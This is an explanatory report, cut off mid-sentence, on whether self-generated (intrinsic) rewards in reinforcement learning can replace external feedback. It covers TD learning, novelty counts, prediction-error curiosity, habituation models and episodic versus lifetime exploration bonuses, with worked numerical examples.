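# Can a learning system's self-generated reward replace external feedback?

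## What a self-generated reward is and what it is meant to replace

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a number called the reward over time. In most applications the reward comes from outside the learner, such as a game's score or a person's rating of its work. A self-generated reward, also called an intrinsic or internal reward, is one the learner computes from its own observations and internal state. It might be high when a camera image looks unlike earlier ones, or when a prediction turns out wrong. Researchers have used such rewards since the early 1990s to make robots and simulated agents explore. More recently, they have used them to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, on questions without an answer key.

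A self-generated reward might replace external feedback, which is any judgement of the learner's behaviour that comes from outside the learner. External feedback includes rewards from the environment, labels ("this picture shows a cup"), and a person's approval or correction. When the feedback is a number the learner is meant to increase, it is an external reward.

### The learning machinery, in numbers

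A small robot operates in a building with a hallway, a doorway and a charging dock, in that order. The robot's position is the state. In each state it has two actions, forward and back, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose between them. At the start, the policy may choose at random. An engineer gives the robot a reward of 10 for reaching the dock, which ends the run, and 0 for every other move.

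Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so for a robot heading straight to the dock, the reward of 10 is worth 10 from the doorway and 9 from the hallway. The program has to estimate these values. Its current forecast of the total discounted reward to come from a state is called the state's value estimate, and the part of the program that makes these forecasts is called the critic.

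One way to correct a forecast is to wait until the run is over and add up what actually came in. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, contrasts this with temporal-difference learning, which makes a correction after every single step by comparing one forecast with the next. The size of the correction depends on the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, V(s) is the estimated value of the state the robot has left, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the state it has entered.

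Suppose the critic values the hallway at 2 and the doorway at 5. The robot rolls from the hallway to the doorway and receives no reward. The TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so the hallway was better than forecast. If the critic adjusts its estimate by a tenth of the error, the hallway's value rises from 2 to 2.25. The robot's next move reaches the dock, where it receives a reward of 10. The run ends there, so the error is 10 + 0 − 5 = 5, and the doorway's value rises to 5.5. On the next run, the hallway's error is 0.9 × 5.5 − 2.25 = 2.7, and its value rises again. If the robot keeps heading for the dock, the hallway's value climbs towards 9 and the doorway's towards 10.

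The same error can train the policy: a positive one makes the action just taken more likely in future. In the hallway, then, the learner had grounds to strengthen a move that earned no reward at all, because the forecast had gone up. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, compares this with what psychologists call secondary reinforcement, where a stimulus that has often come before food becomes rewarding in its own right. (Barto's terms differ slightly. The forecaster is the "adaptive critic", and plain "critic" means whatever issues the reward.)

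The TD error is self-generated in the sense that the robot's program computes it from its own forecasts, but everything the robot has learned about the value of the hallway and doorway comes from the engineer's reward of 10. Without that reward, and with both estimates starting at zero, the TD error would be 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 on every move, however long the robot drove around.

A self-generated reward is used as r in the formula. Suppose the program sets r to 1 the first time the robot enters the doorway. The error becomes 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the hallway's estimate rises to 0.1. The robot has begun to learn without a dock, and the critic and the policy update need no changes. For Barto, the whole approach starts from the idea that the learning process is the same whatever the source of the reward, so the task is to find a good way to produce one.

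### Computed inside, chosen outside

"Self-generated" can refer to where the reward is computed, who chose its formula, or whether anyone outside the system judges the result. People who disagree about whether such a reward can replace external feedback are often using the word in different senses.

Location is the least informative criterion for calling a reward self-generated. Barto points out that every reward signal in an animal arises inside the body. A pat on the head or a word of praise is an outside event, but the nervous system turns it into reward. By location alone, all animal learning would run on self-generated reward, and so would a chess program that detects its own checkmates. Barto therefore treats "the learner" as one component of the animal or robot, with the reward machinery elsewhere in the same body. In practice, the two need to be separate because the learning component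 must not have complete control over its reward. If it could set the reward to any value, it could choose the largest one and would have nothing left to learn.

Definitions of intrinsic reward that don't depend on location still disagree about borderline cases. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, counts a reward as intrinsic if it uses only what the agent observes during its lifetime and no hidden facts about the environment. By this definition, a robot that rewards itself for a rising battery reading has an intrinsic reward. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, classifies motivations by purpose. Those that serve to obtain material resources or accomplish a user's goals are extrinsic, and those that drive learners to acquire knowledge and skills are intrinsic. The battery reward would then probably be extrinsic, like hunger.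 Baldassarre also distinguishes the two kinds by whether they return after being satisfied. Hunger comes back after a meal, whereas the pull of a particular piece of information tends to go away for good once the learner has it, unless the learner forgets it.

Barto doubts that a sharp line separates extrinsic from intrinsic rewards and proposes a continuum instead, which seems right for rewards in general. The rewards most relevant to this report's question are well towards the intrinsic end: novelty (how unlike past experience an observation is), surprise (how far it departs from what the learner predicted at that moment) and learning progress (how fast the learner's prediction error is falling). All three depend on what the learner has already experienced, so an outside observer could not determine them from the scene alone.

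The robot in the example computes its reward without help, but an engineer chose the formula. The engineer decided that a first visit is worth 1 and decided what counts as a separate place, so the idea that new places are worth visiting came from outside the robot. For animals, the formula comes from evolution.

External feedback can also enter when the trained systems are judged. Suppose the engineer trains twenty robots on the first-visit reward and ships the one that finds the dock fastest. No robot received an external reward during training, but the engineer still used outside judgement to choose which robot to keep. A cleaner arrangement is the hidden-reward test, in which the experimenter withholds the external reward during training and uses it only to score the finished result.

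### Why outside feedback is often missing

Belikov describes reinforcement learning as highly effective when the external reward is dense, meaning that it gives the learner useful information at almost every step. Most tasks lack such a reward. The natural reward may arrive only after a long run of correct actions, and a learner that starts by acting at random may never reach it. An engineer can add rewards for intermediate steps, but these are easy to get wrong. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

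A robot without labels still has its cameras and joint sensors, and objects still move when it pushes them, but it gets no feedback on whether its attempts succeed. A person could record whether each grasp succeeded, or sensors on the table could detect it, but the robot may need thousands of attempts, and the next task needs a new set-up.

For a game-playing agent, the missing feedback is usually the score. Some games award points very rarely. The standard example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to complete a long series of precise moves before earning any points. In other experiments, researchers switch the score off to see what the agent does without it. In both cases, the agent still receives a new screen after every action.

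A language model's labels might be correct answers to mathematics problems, the results of running programs against tests, or people's choices of the better of two replies. People have to write or check many of these labels, and many questions have no agreed answer. Without labels, the model has only the questions and its own output, unless its designers connect it to a tool or another source of evidence. A robot without labels still gets plenty of new information about its surroundings, whereas a language model may get none, so it is risky to apply a result from one to the other.

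Feedback can also be missing because no one has set a task yet. Barto argues that a machine could use this idle time to build skills for later jobs. This is perhaps the most natural use of a self-generated reward, since there is no external objective for it to conflict with.

### From curiosity and boredom to present use

Lenat's AM (1976), a program for mathematical discovery, was a forerunner. Its search followed hand-written definitions of what makes a concept interesting. The line of work that led to present systems starts with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His 1991 paper, *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, combined a controller, which chooses actions, with a world model, which learns to predict the next sensor readings. The controller receives reward whenever the model's prediction is wrong, so it learns to bring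 about situations that the model predicts badly. As the model trains on those situations, its predictions improve, the reward shrinks, and the controller moves on to something else. Schmidhuber called the two halves of this cycle curiosity and boredom.

In the same year, Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, identified a flaw in rewarding prediction error. Where the world is random, predictions stay wrong and the reward never fades, so the controller gets stuck on noise. The revised system instead rewarded improvement in the reliability of the model's predictions. Schmidhuber (2010) dates the error-based reward to 1990 and the improvement-based one to 1991. The revised system was tested in a simulated two-dimensional world with 100 states, in which some reactions followed rules and others were random. The model's error on the rule-governed part fell up to ten times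 faster than under random exploration. The result is encouraging but narrow, because the score measured prediction and the agent never had to use its knowledge. Schmidhuber defined the algorithm's reward as the sum of the external reward "if there is any" and the change in confidence, so this early design already left room for external feedback.

The idea then moved into developmental robotics, a field that models robot learning on infancy. Baldassarre credits work by Barto and colleagues in 2004 with tying it firmly to reinforcement learning, through rewards for gaining competence at skills. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, highlight two later landmarks: a 2007 robot dog that directed its own learning towards harder and harder situations, and agents that reached record scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*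 from 2016 on. By then deep neural networks had brought the subject into mainstream machine learning. Current work includes language models whose reward is their own confidence in an answer, whereas the 1991 design sent the controller to the places where its model did badly.

### Three answers to the question

The strongest claim for self-generated reward is that a learner with a good enough reward of its own, in rich enough surroundings, will develop useful behaviour without any outside objective. Belikov treats this as an open question and asks whether intrinsic rewards can support adaptation and specialisation among many agents that share no external goal. The motivation comes from biology, where organisms are not given a reward function from outside. Belikov acknowledges that existing intrinsic rewards fail in characteristic ways, and expects that more capable systems may need several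 complementary rewards along with memory, communication and constraints such as limited energy.

A more theoretical argument leads to the same answer. According to Barto, Schmidhuber holds that the ability to control the world comes from behaviour aimed at predicting it better. If that is true, a reward for better prediction should yield useful skills as a by-product. Barto thinks the reverse, that prediction is useful only because it helps with control. People cannot control the weather, but a forecast lets them cancel a picnic or carry an umbrella. On this view, a learner could become very good at predicting things that never help it do anything. Barto leaves the dispute open.

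A more cautious answer is that self-generated reward supports external feedback. It gets the learner to explore, or to acquire general skills in advance, and external feedback then determines what counts as success. Baldassarre, for example, judges each part of a robot's intelligence by its usefulness to the user, and intrinsic motivation becomes useful late, when the robot applies what it has learned. That delay makes a given reward hard to evaluate, so Baldassarre recommends splitting the learner's life into two phases. The 2019 REAL competition worked this way. A simulated robot with a camera, an arm and a gripper first played with objects, with no goals or reward. The organisers then asked it to recreate particular arrangements of those objects and scored the results. Many systems skip the separate phases and add a novelty bonus to an external reward that is too rare to learn from by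 itself.

The remaining answer is that a self-generated reward works only because a designer or evolution has chosen it well. Barto's evolutionary argument gives some support to this view. He argues that animals find exploration and play rewarding because, over many generations, these activities led, indirectly and unreliably, to survival and offspring. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated this idea, judging reward functions by the evolutionary fitness of the agents that learned from them. Barto also concludes that the best reward will depend on the range of tasks the agent will face, and he doubts that any single principle covers every case. He doesn't go quite so far as to say that a self-generated reward works only because it was chosen well. Still, if the best reward depends on the tasks, whoever chooses it needs to know something about them, and that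 knowledge comes from outside the learner.

These positions are more compatible than they seem. Barto's account of where good rewards come from is consistent with Baldassarre's two phases, and someone who thinks a self-generated reward can suffice may also accept that an engineer chose it. The sharper disagreement is about whether, once the formula is in place, the learner still needs outside correction before its behaviour is useful. A hidden-reward test addresses this question directly, but it does not measure how much the designer's choice of formula contributed unless the experimenter also tries other formulas on the same tasks.

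## Measuring novelty and letting it wear off

In the hallway example, the robot received a reward of 1 the first time it entered the doorway and nothing after that. This rule treats novelty as all or nothing. A finer rule has to give a partial reward for a place that resembles one the robot has already visited. It also has to specify how fast the reward fades with repeated visits and whether it ever recovers.

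### Counting visits

The simplest graded measure is a count. If N(s) is the number of times the learner has visited state s, including the present visit, the reward can be

b(s) = 1/√N(s)

If the reward is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) mention an alternative in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, 1/N(s), which falls faster. Counting needs no training, and an engineer can check by hand why a state earned a given reward.

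A count can also take account of how much else the learner has seen. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, studied people finding their way through an environment with 11 states. They defined the novelty of a state after t observations as

novelty(s) = −log p(s), where p(s) = (N(s) + 1)/(t + 11)

With natural logarithms, a state that has come up five times in five observations has a novelty of about 1.0. If it has come up five times in 500 observations, its novelty is 4.4. So a state slowly becomes novel again while the learner visits other states, which does not happen under the 1/√N rule.

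Both versions break down on camera images. Hardly any two images match pixel for pixel, so nearly every image has a count of one and they all look equally new. Pseudo-counts get round this. The designer trains a model that estimates the probability of each observation, then infers a count from how much that probability rises after one more sighting. If it rises from ρ to ρ′, the pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

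*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which a model initially assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of four possible observations. Seeing one of them raises its probability to 2/5, which gives a pseudo-count of 0.25 × 0.6/0.15 = 1 and a reward of 1. Seeing it again raises its probability to 3/6, so the pseudo-count rises to 2 and the reward drops to 0.71. Ordinary counting would work just as well here. With images, though, a good model also raises the probability of similar images, so an image can have a substantial pseudo-count the first time it appears.

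### Comparing with stored examples

In ordinary speech, something is novel if we have no memory of it. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, describe methods that follow this idea fairly literally by searching a store of past observations. To keep the search manageable, many systems store prototypes, each a typical example standing for a cluster of similar observations. The distance from a new observation v to a prototype w is

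d = Σᵢ (wᵢ − vᵢ)²

where i runs over the sensor readings. The further the observation is from its nearest prototype, the newer it is.

Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro (2000), in *Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation*, built such a memory for a mobile robot with 16 sonar sensors. It held a ten-by-ten grid of prototypes. For each sonar scan, the program found the nearest prototype and moved it and its eight neighbours on the grid a quarter of the way towards the scan. The novelty score depended on how often the robot had already matched that prototype, not on how far the scan was from it.

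Prototypes tolerate small differences, and an engineer can look up which prototype the program matched to a scan. But a store of fixed size can fill up, and the program then matches something new to an old prototype and treats it as familiar. The same researchers acknowledge this problem in *A Real-Time Novelty Detector For A Mobile Robot* (2000).

Other systems keep individual states instead of prototypes. *ELEMENT* (2024) rewards a state by its distance to its nearest neighbours among the stored ones. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, convert distances into a soft count. Each of the nearest stored states adds

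K = ε/(d²/dₘ² + ε)

to the count, where d is now the ordinary straight-line distance, dₘ² is a running average of the squared distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, and ε is 0.001. The reward is then roughly one over the square root of the total. An exact match adds 1 to the count, while a stored state at the typical distance adds only 0.001. To add a half, it has to be within about 3% of the typical distance. The method therefore forgives very little, and only near-duplicates count as repeats.

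### Two kinds of prediction error

A learner can also do without a store and use the error of a trained network. One option is Schmidhuber's original curiosity reward, the error in predicting the next state:

b = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖²

where ŝ′ is the prediction and s′ is what happened. The predictor may be useful later for planning, but its error has several causes. Burda and colleagues list four: the network has seen few similar examples, the outcome is random, the network lacks the information or capacity to predict it, or training has failed to find a good solution. Only the shortage of examples has anything to do with novelty.

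Their alternative, random network distillation, gives the network an artificial task. A second network f, with random weights that never change, turns each observation x into a list of numbers. The predictor f̂ trains to produce the same list, and its error is the reward:

b(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers are meaningless, but the same image always produces the same list, so chance does not add to the error. The designer can also give both networks the same structure, which guarantees that an accurate copy exists. The remaining error comes mostly from a lack of similar examples or from unfinished training.

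To check whether prediction error tracks novelty, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on a mixture of handwritten zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images fixed. The more examples of the other digit they included, the smaller the error on new examples of it. The error therefore roughly reflects how many similar images the predictor has seen, even when the exact image is new. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the error jumped when the player lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. The largest jump came when the player first handled a torch.

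In the digit experiment, ordinary training did not copy the random network perfectly everywhere. A powerful enough training method might, which would leave no error to mark novelty, even on images the learner has never seen. The inputs also need careful scaling, because the random network is fixed and cannot adjust to them.

In *Venture*, Yardımcı (2026) used a much larger system, a pretrained robot policy that works from camera images and written instructions, and fitted the copying network on tasks the policy could already solve. The network then rated an episode of a never-solved task as more novel than an episode of a solved one 82 to 84% of the time, where chance is 50%. This is good evidence that the network can measure novelty, but it doesn't show that rewarding novelty helps. In a first pair of training runs, adding the novelty reward brought no gain on the unsolved tasks.

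### New but expected, familiar but unexpected

Copying error is technically a prediction error, but it measures novelty because it depends only on the present observation and past training. The error of a next-state predictor measures surprise. According to Barto and colleagues, novelty comes from comparing an observation with memory, while surprise comes from comparing it with an expectation.

Xu and colleagues give the example of a kitchen whose fridge has gone for repair. Suppose a woman has seen the kitchen 98 times, always with the fridge. Their formula adds one imaginary sighting to each count, so the kitchen has a frequency of 99/100 with the fridge and 1/100 without it. Her flatmate has told her that the repair firm is coming today, so she is 95% sure the fridge will be gone, and it is. The novelty of the kitchen without the fridge is the negative logarithm of its frequency, −ln 0.01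 = 4.6, and the surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave it, −ln 0.95 = 0.05.

The next day she again expects a gap with 95% confidence, but the firm has brought the fridge back early. She has seen this kitchen 98 times, so its novelty is 0.02. Its surprise is −ln 0.05 = 3.0.

Novelty and surprise are both measured here as a negative log probability. For novelty, the probability is how often the observation has occurred overall. For surprise, it is how likely the learner thought the observation was at that moment. Barto and colleagues are wary of defining novelty as low probability, because this assumes that the learner can list in advance everything it might observe. That assumption was safe for Xu and colleagues, whose participants had seen all the images beforehand, but a robot in an unfamiliar building would have no such list.

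A novelty reward sends a learner to rarely visited places, even if it could have predicted what was there, while a surprise reward sends it back to familiar places where its predictions fail. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (Yamani, Williams and MacDonald, 2026) combines the two. It measures novelty by how badly a compression network reconstructs the current image, and surprise by the error in predicting the next compressed state. It adds these measures, so the balance between them depends partly on the scale of the compressed states.

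### Stanley's equation

None of these measures is a model of boredom as such. Habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated stimulus, is a well-studied process in animals, and some engineers have borrowed its mathematics directly. The usual choice is an equation that Stanley published in 1976:

τ dy/dt = α(y₀ − y) − S

Here y is the current strength of the response. In Stanley's model it is the strength of a connection between nerve cells, and in a robot it can serve as the novelty score of one prototype. Its starting value is y₀, and dy/dt is its rate of change. S is the strength of the stimulus, typically 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The constant α sets how strongly the response pulls back towards y₀. The constant τ sets the pace, and a larger τ makes everything slower. (The captions in both papers by Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro state the reverse, but their own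 settings fit the equation.)

Suppose y starts at y₀ = 1, with α = 1.05 and τ = 3.3, and changes by [α(y₀ − y) − S]/τ in each step. While the stimulus is present, S = 1, so the first change is (1.05 × 0 − 1)/3.3 = −0.30 and y falls to 0.70. The term α(y₀ − y), which pulls y back toward y₀, is now 1.05 × 0.30, so the next change is smaller, about −0.21, and y falls to 0.49. y stops falling when the two terms balance, at y₀ − S/α = 1 − 1/1.05, or about 0.05. If the stimulus then disappears, S becomes 0 and y rises back toward 1.

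| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus present (S = 1) | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Stimulus withdrawn (S = 0) | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Each step closes about 32% of the remaining gap (1.05/3.3), so with these settings interest returns as fast as it faded. This may be too fast in practice. In their real-time detector, Marsland and colleagues used τ = 3.33 for the prototype that matched the current scan and τ = 100 for prototypes at rest. With these values, a feature became familiar within a few sightings, but its novelty took about 280 presentations of other things to recover.

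The researchers wanted novelty to recover over time because an inspection robot should keep noticing rare events. A plain counter would eventually treat a rare event as familiar, however long the gaps between its appearances. To test recovery, they let the robot learn a corridor with its doors closed, then opened one door and trained it on the changed corridor. Over three training runs, the open door lost its novelty. After each run, they closed the door and sent the robot past it with learning switched off. The closed door, familiar at the start, scored as more novel each time. The experiment tested only the novelty score, because a separate wall-following routine steered the robot.

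Wang (1994), in *A Neural Model of Synaptic Plasticity Underlying Short-term and Long-term Habituation*, points out that Stanley's equation covers only short-term habituation. An animal that has habituated once does so faster the next time, but in the equation a response that has recovered to 1 habituates at the same rate as before. Wang adds a second variable that slows recovery as exposure accumulates. A strong stimulus can also push y below zero. With S = 2 and α = 1.05, for example, y settles near −0.9. Multiplying S by y prevents this, because the stimulus then has less effect as y approaches zero. The equation also has no term for other stimuli, so it can't reproduce dishabituation, the quick return of a faded response when a different stimulus appears.

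### Fading that comes from learning

A reward based on prediction error fades without any such equation, as in Schmidhuber's cycle of curiosity and boredom. How fast it fades depends on the network, the learning rate and how much the new experience resembles the old. It doesn't fade when the input is noise, as Schmidhuber pointed out in 1991. In an example from Viteri and colleagues, a display shows one of two colours at random. A surprise reward stays at one bit for each colour shown, whereas a count-based reward for the same colour falls to 0.1 by the hundredth time it appears.

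This kind of interest returns when the surroundings change or the learner reaches somewhere unfamiliar, but not through the passage of time alone. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes an agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward based on learning progress. The reward declined as the agent ran out of new places, then spiked after about 20 million steps when the agent entered a region it had never seen. Interest can also return by accident if later training overwrites what the network had learned.

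The two kinds of fading therefore differ in what the system forgets when interest returns. When a response recovers under Stanley's equation, the robot can keep its prototype of the door, so it still recognises the door and loses only the record of having seen it too often. In a next-state predictor, the same weights hold the knowledge and determine the interest, so interest in a door can return only if predictions about the door get worse. That loss of accuracy matters little for the copying network, because its knowledge had no other use.

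Yardımcı's method adds an explicit step to the implicit approach. It subtracts a running average from the copying error, divides by a running standard deviation, and gives a reward only when the result is positive. A state must therefore be more novel than the recent average to be rewarded, so a half-familiar state may be rewarded during a dull stretch but not during an eventful one.

Researchers disagree about whether interest in a familiar state should ever return. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026), which concerns agents that explore software through its graphical interface, argues that a visited state must never register as novel again, because otherwise the agent can collect reward by cycling through a few states. Suppose an agent receives y in Stanley's equation as its reward and circles four places indefinitely, so that each place has one step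 of stimulus and three of rest. With τ = 3.3 throughout, the reward for every visit is about 0.88, nearly as much as for a new place. With τ = 100 during rest, the reward settles at about 0.14. Slow recovery removes most of the incentive to cycle and still lets rare events stand out, which seems a reasonable compromise for a robot whose surroundings change.

### One episode or a whole lifetime

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues point out that once a state's novelty has permanently worn off, the agent has no reason to return to it, even if it leads to unexplored places. In their system, the memory that determines novelty is empty at the start of each episode, which is one run from a starting point to a reset. A room the agent has entered a thousand times in earlier episodes is new again the first time the agent enters it in the current episode, and familiar the second time. Lifetime novelty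 compares a state with everything the agent has ever experienced. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) and much of the literature call these two kinds of reward episodic and global bonuses, respectively.

*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared lifetime and per-episode bonuses in small maze games. The lifetime bonus was 1/√N, and the per-episode bonus was 1 for a first visit within the episode. Both were added to an external reward for reaching the exit, which the agents almost never earned without a bonus. The table gives the average external reward over five training runs, out of a maximum of about 1.

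| Task | What the program counts | Number of maps | Lifetime bonus | Per-episode bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms | positions | 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Rooms | positions | 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Rooms | positions | 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Rooms | positions | new map each time | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Corridors | positions | 1 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Rooms | on-screen messages | new map each time | 0.99 | 0.59 |

When the map changes, a lifetime count of positions is misleading. Having visited the top-left corner of one map makes the top-left corner of every other map look familiar, although it may contain something else. The corridor task shows the opposite problem. If an episode is just long enough to walk down one corridor, every corridor pays the same per-episode bonus, and the agent has no reason to try a different one next time. The lifetime bonus runs out in the corridors it has already tried. (The per-episode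 results there varied greatly between runs.)

Henaff and colleagues found that multiplying the two bonuses gave more reliable results across both kinds of task. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also multiply, scaling a per-episode reward by a lifetime factor that comes from random network distillation and is limited to between 1 and 5. The agent can get up to five times the per-episode reward for a state that is rare over its lifetime, and it still gets the full per-episode reward for a thoroughly familiar one, so exploration never stops completely.

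All this depends on someone deciding when an episode ends. A robot that works in one building for years has no natural restarts, unlike a video game. Slow recovery under Stanley's equation could partly replace resets for such a robot, because it renews interest gradually.

### Interest that peaks at moderate novelty

The rewards described so far are highest for whatever is strangest. An older view in psychology holds that interest peaks when things are moderately novel. *A Review of the Relationship between Novelty, Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Dhakan and colleagues, 2017) cites Hunt's idea of an optimal incongruity between what an animal knows and what it perceives, and related proposals that animals seek an optimal level of stimulation. A learner has nothing left to learn from something too familiar, and something too strange may be dangerous or have too little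 in common with what the learner already knows to be learned from.

The resulting graph is an inverted U, often called the Wundt curve after the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt. A designer can build it by subtracting one S-shaped curve from another: a curve for the attraction of novelty, and a curve for aversion that starts to rise later. With novelty n between 0 and 1, an illustrative version is

interest = σ(10(n − 0.3)) − σ(10(n − 0.7)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

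This gives 0.05 at n = 0, 0.76 at n = 0.5 and 0.05 again at n = 1.

With this curve, a wholly unfamiliar object in the worked example of habituation attracts little interest at first, becomes attractive after a couple of exposures, and then grows dull. As novelty falls from 1 to 0.70, 0.49, 0.35 and 0.25, interest goes from about 0.05 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

Barto and colleagues quote the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's view that any stimulus new to an adult must resemble many familiar ones, so adults rarely meet extreme novelty. But everything is extremely novel to a robot with an empty memory, and a reward that follows this curve would stay close to zero until the robot had got used to its surroundings some other way. The designer also has to guess where the curve should peak. Rewarding learning progress can avoid this guess, because progress is low both where the learner has nothing left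 to learn and where it can't yet improve.

### What counts as the same thing

All of these measures depend on which observations count as similar. If two observations count as the same, seeing one reduces the novelty of the other. In the robot's grid of prototypes, Marsland and colleagues let the novelty of the matched prototype's neighbours fade too, but more slowly, with τ = 14.3 instead of 3.33. One sighting lowers the matched prototype's novelty from 1 to 0.70 and its neighbours' only to 0.93, so similar scans also become slightly less novel.

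Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust (2019), in *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain*, distinguish two requirements for measuring novelty. Different views of one object should count as the same thing, or the learner could find endless novelty by tilting its camera. Seeing one object should also make similar objects somewhat less novel. A monkey looking for fruit would do well to treat another green leaf as familiar, even if it has never seen that particular leaf.

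Similarity need not be symmetrical, at least in animals. Wang describes an experiment by Ewert and Kehl in which toads got used to a triangle pointing left and then responded readily to its mirror image, which pointed right. Toads that first got used to the triangle pointing right hardly responded to the one pointing left. A distance formula such as d above cannot reproduce this, because the distance between two shapes is the same in either direction.

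Engineers mostly control which observations count as similar by choosing the features on which they compute novelty. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built a maze whose walls change colour at random at every step, so the agent almost never sees the same image twice. Novelty computed on raw images would not wear off there. They therefore trained a network to predict, from two successive images, which action the agent had taken between them. Wall colour doesn't help with that prediction, so training does not push the network to represent it, and the colours have little effect on novelty computed from the network's output.

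Leaving out too much causes the opposite error. If two corridors in different parts of a building look identical, a measure based only on the current image treats the second as familiar even though the agent has never been there. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* makes this point about two current bonuses, arguing that novelty should depend on the agent's history as well as its present view when it sees only part of its surroundings.

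The choice of features can decide whether a measure works. In the maze experiments of Henaff and colleagues, the lifetime bonus failed completely on ever-changing maps when the program counted positions, but reached near-perfect scores when it counted on-screen messages instead. Yardımcı found something similar with the robot policy. Within one pool of 90 tasks, the copying error picked out unsolved tasks 81 to 89% of the time when it was computed on the output of the part that reads images and instructions. It did so 44 to 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when it was computed on the input to the part that produces the robot's movements.

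## What the learner's own value estimates can add

A novelty reward arrives only when the learner reaches the new place. As with the charging dock, value estimates let the learner credit the earlier moves that lead there. Designers have also tried rewarding the learner when its value estimates change, when they turn out wrong and, in systems with several critics, when the critics disagree.

### How a fading reward spreads backwards

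Suppose a robot travels along a corridor with a start, a middle and an end, and each run finishes when it reaches the end. Only the end counts as new. Its reward fades with each run as in the worked example of habituation, from 1.00 to 0.70, 0.49 and so on, without recovering in between. The discount factor is 0.9, all value estimates begin at zero, and the critic adjusts each estimate by half the TD error.

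On the first run, the move from start to middle has an error of zero because the critic's estimates are still zero. The move to the end has an error of 1, which raises the middle's estimate to 0.50. On the second run, the first move has an error of 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45, which raises the start's estimate to 0.23. The table shows the reward on each run and the estimates after that run.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
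|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the end | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Value of the middle | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Value of the start | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

The critic's estimate for the start peaks on the fourth run, when the reward has already fallen by about two-thirds. By the eighth run, the reward at the end is 0.11, which is worth only 0.10 from the start, but the critic's estimate for the start is still 0.24. Smaller corrections make the lag longer. If the critic corrects a tenth of each error instead of half, its estimate for the start peaks on about the fifteenth run, when the reward has fallen to 0.05, close to its floor.

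The lag matters when the robot has somewhere better to go. Suppose the start also opens onto a cupboard that would give a reward of 1.00. The robot has never entered it, so the critic's estimate for the cupboard is zero, while its estimate for the middle is 0.16. A robot that always moves to the neighbour with the higher estimate would keep walking down the corridor and never try the cupboard, because the fading reward stays slightly above zero.

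Designers usually get round this by adding some random moves. They can also start every estimate high, so that places the robot hasn't tried look better than places it has. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) cites earlier results for tasks where the aim is to reach a goal. If the estimates start too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start high and the environment contains no randomness, it grows only polynomially.

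Storing past moves can make the lag worse. Many learners train on stored moves repeatedly, so the reward of 1.00 from the first run may stay in the store long after the end has stopped being new. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (Griesbach and D'Eramo, 2025) describes a remedy from Whitney and colleagues (2021). Their program recalculates the novelty reward each time it trains on a stored move, and it updates the exploring part of the learner more aggressively than the rest.

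In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018) built a learner that relies on this backward spread. One of its models predicts the next state from the present state and the action, while a second predicts it without the action as input. The reward is the most recent decrease in the gap between the two predictions, so it disappears once the second model's predictions match the first's. Yu and colleagues call this loss of value "boredom". A critic forecasts these rewards, and the policy maximizes the present reward plus the discounted forecast. Agents with boredom consistently learned better models of their surroundings than agents without it.

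### Rewarding a rise in value

Instead of waiting for something new, a program could reward the robot whenever its prospects improve. The reward would be the discounted change in value:

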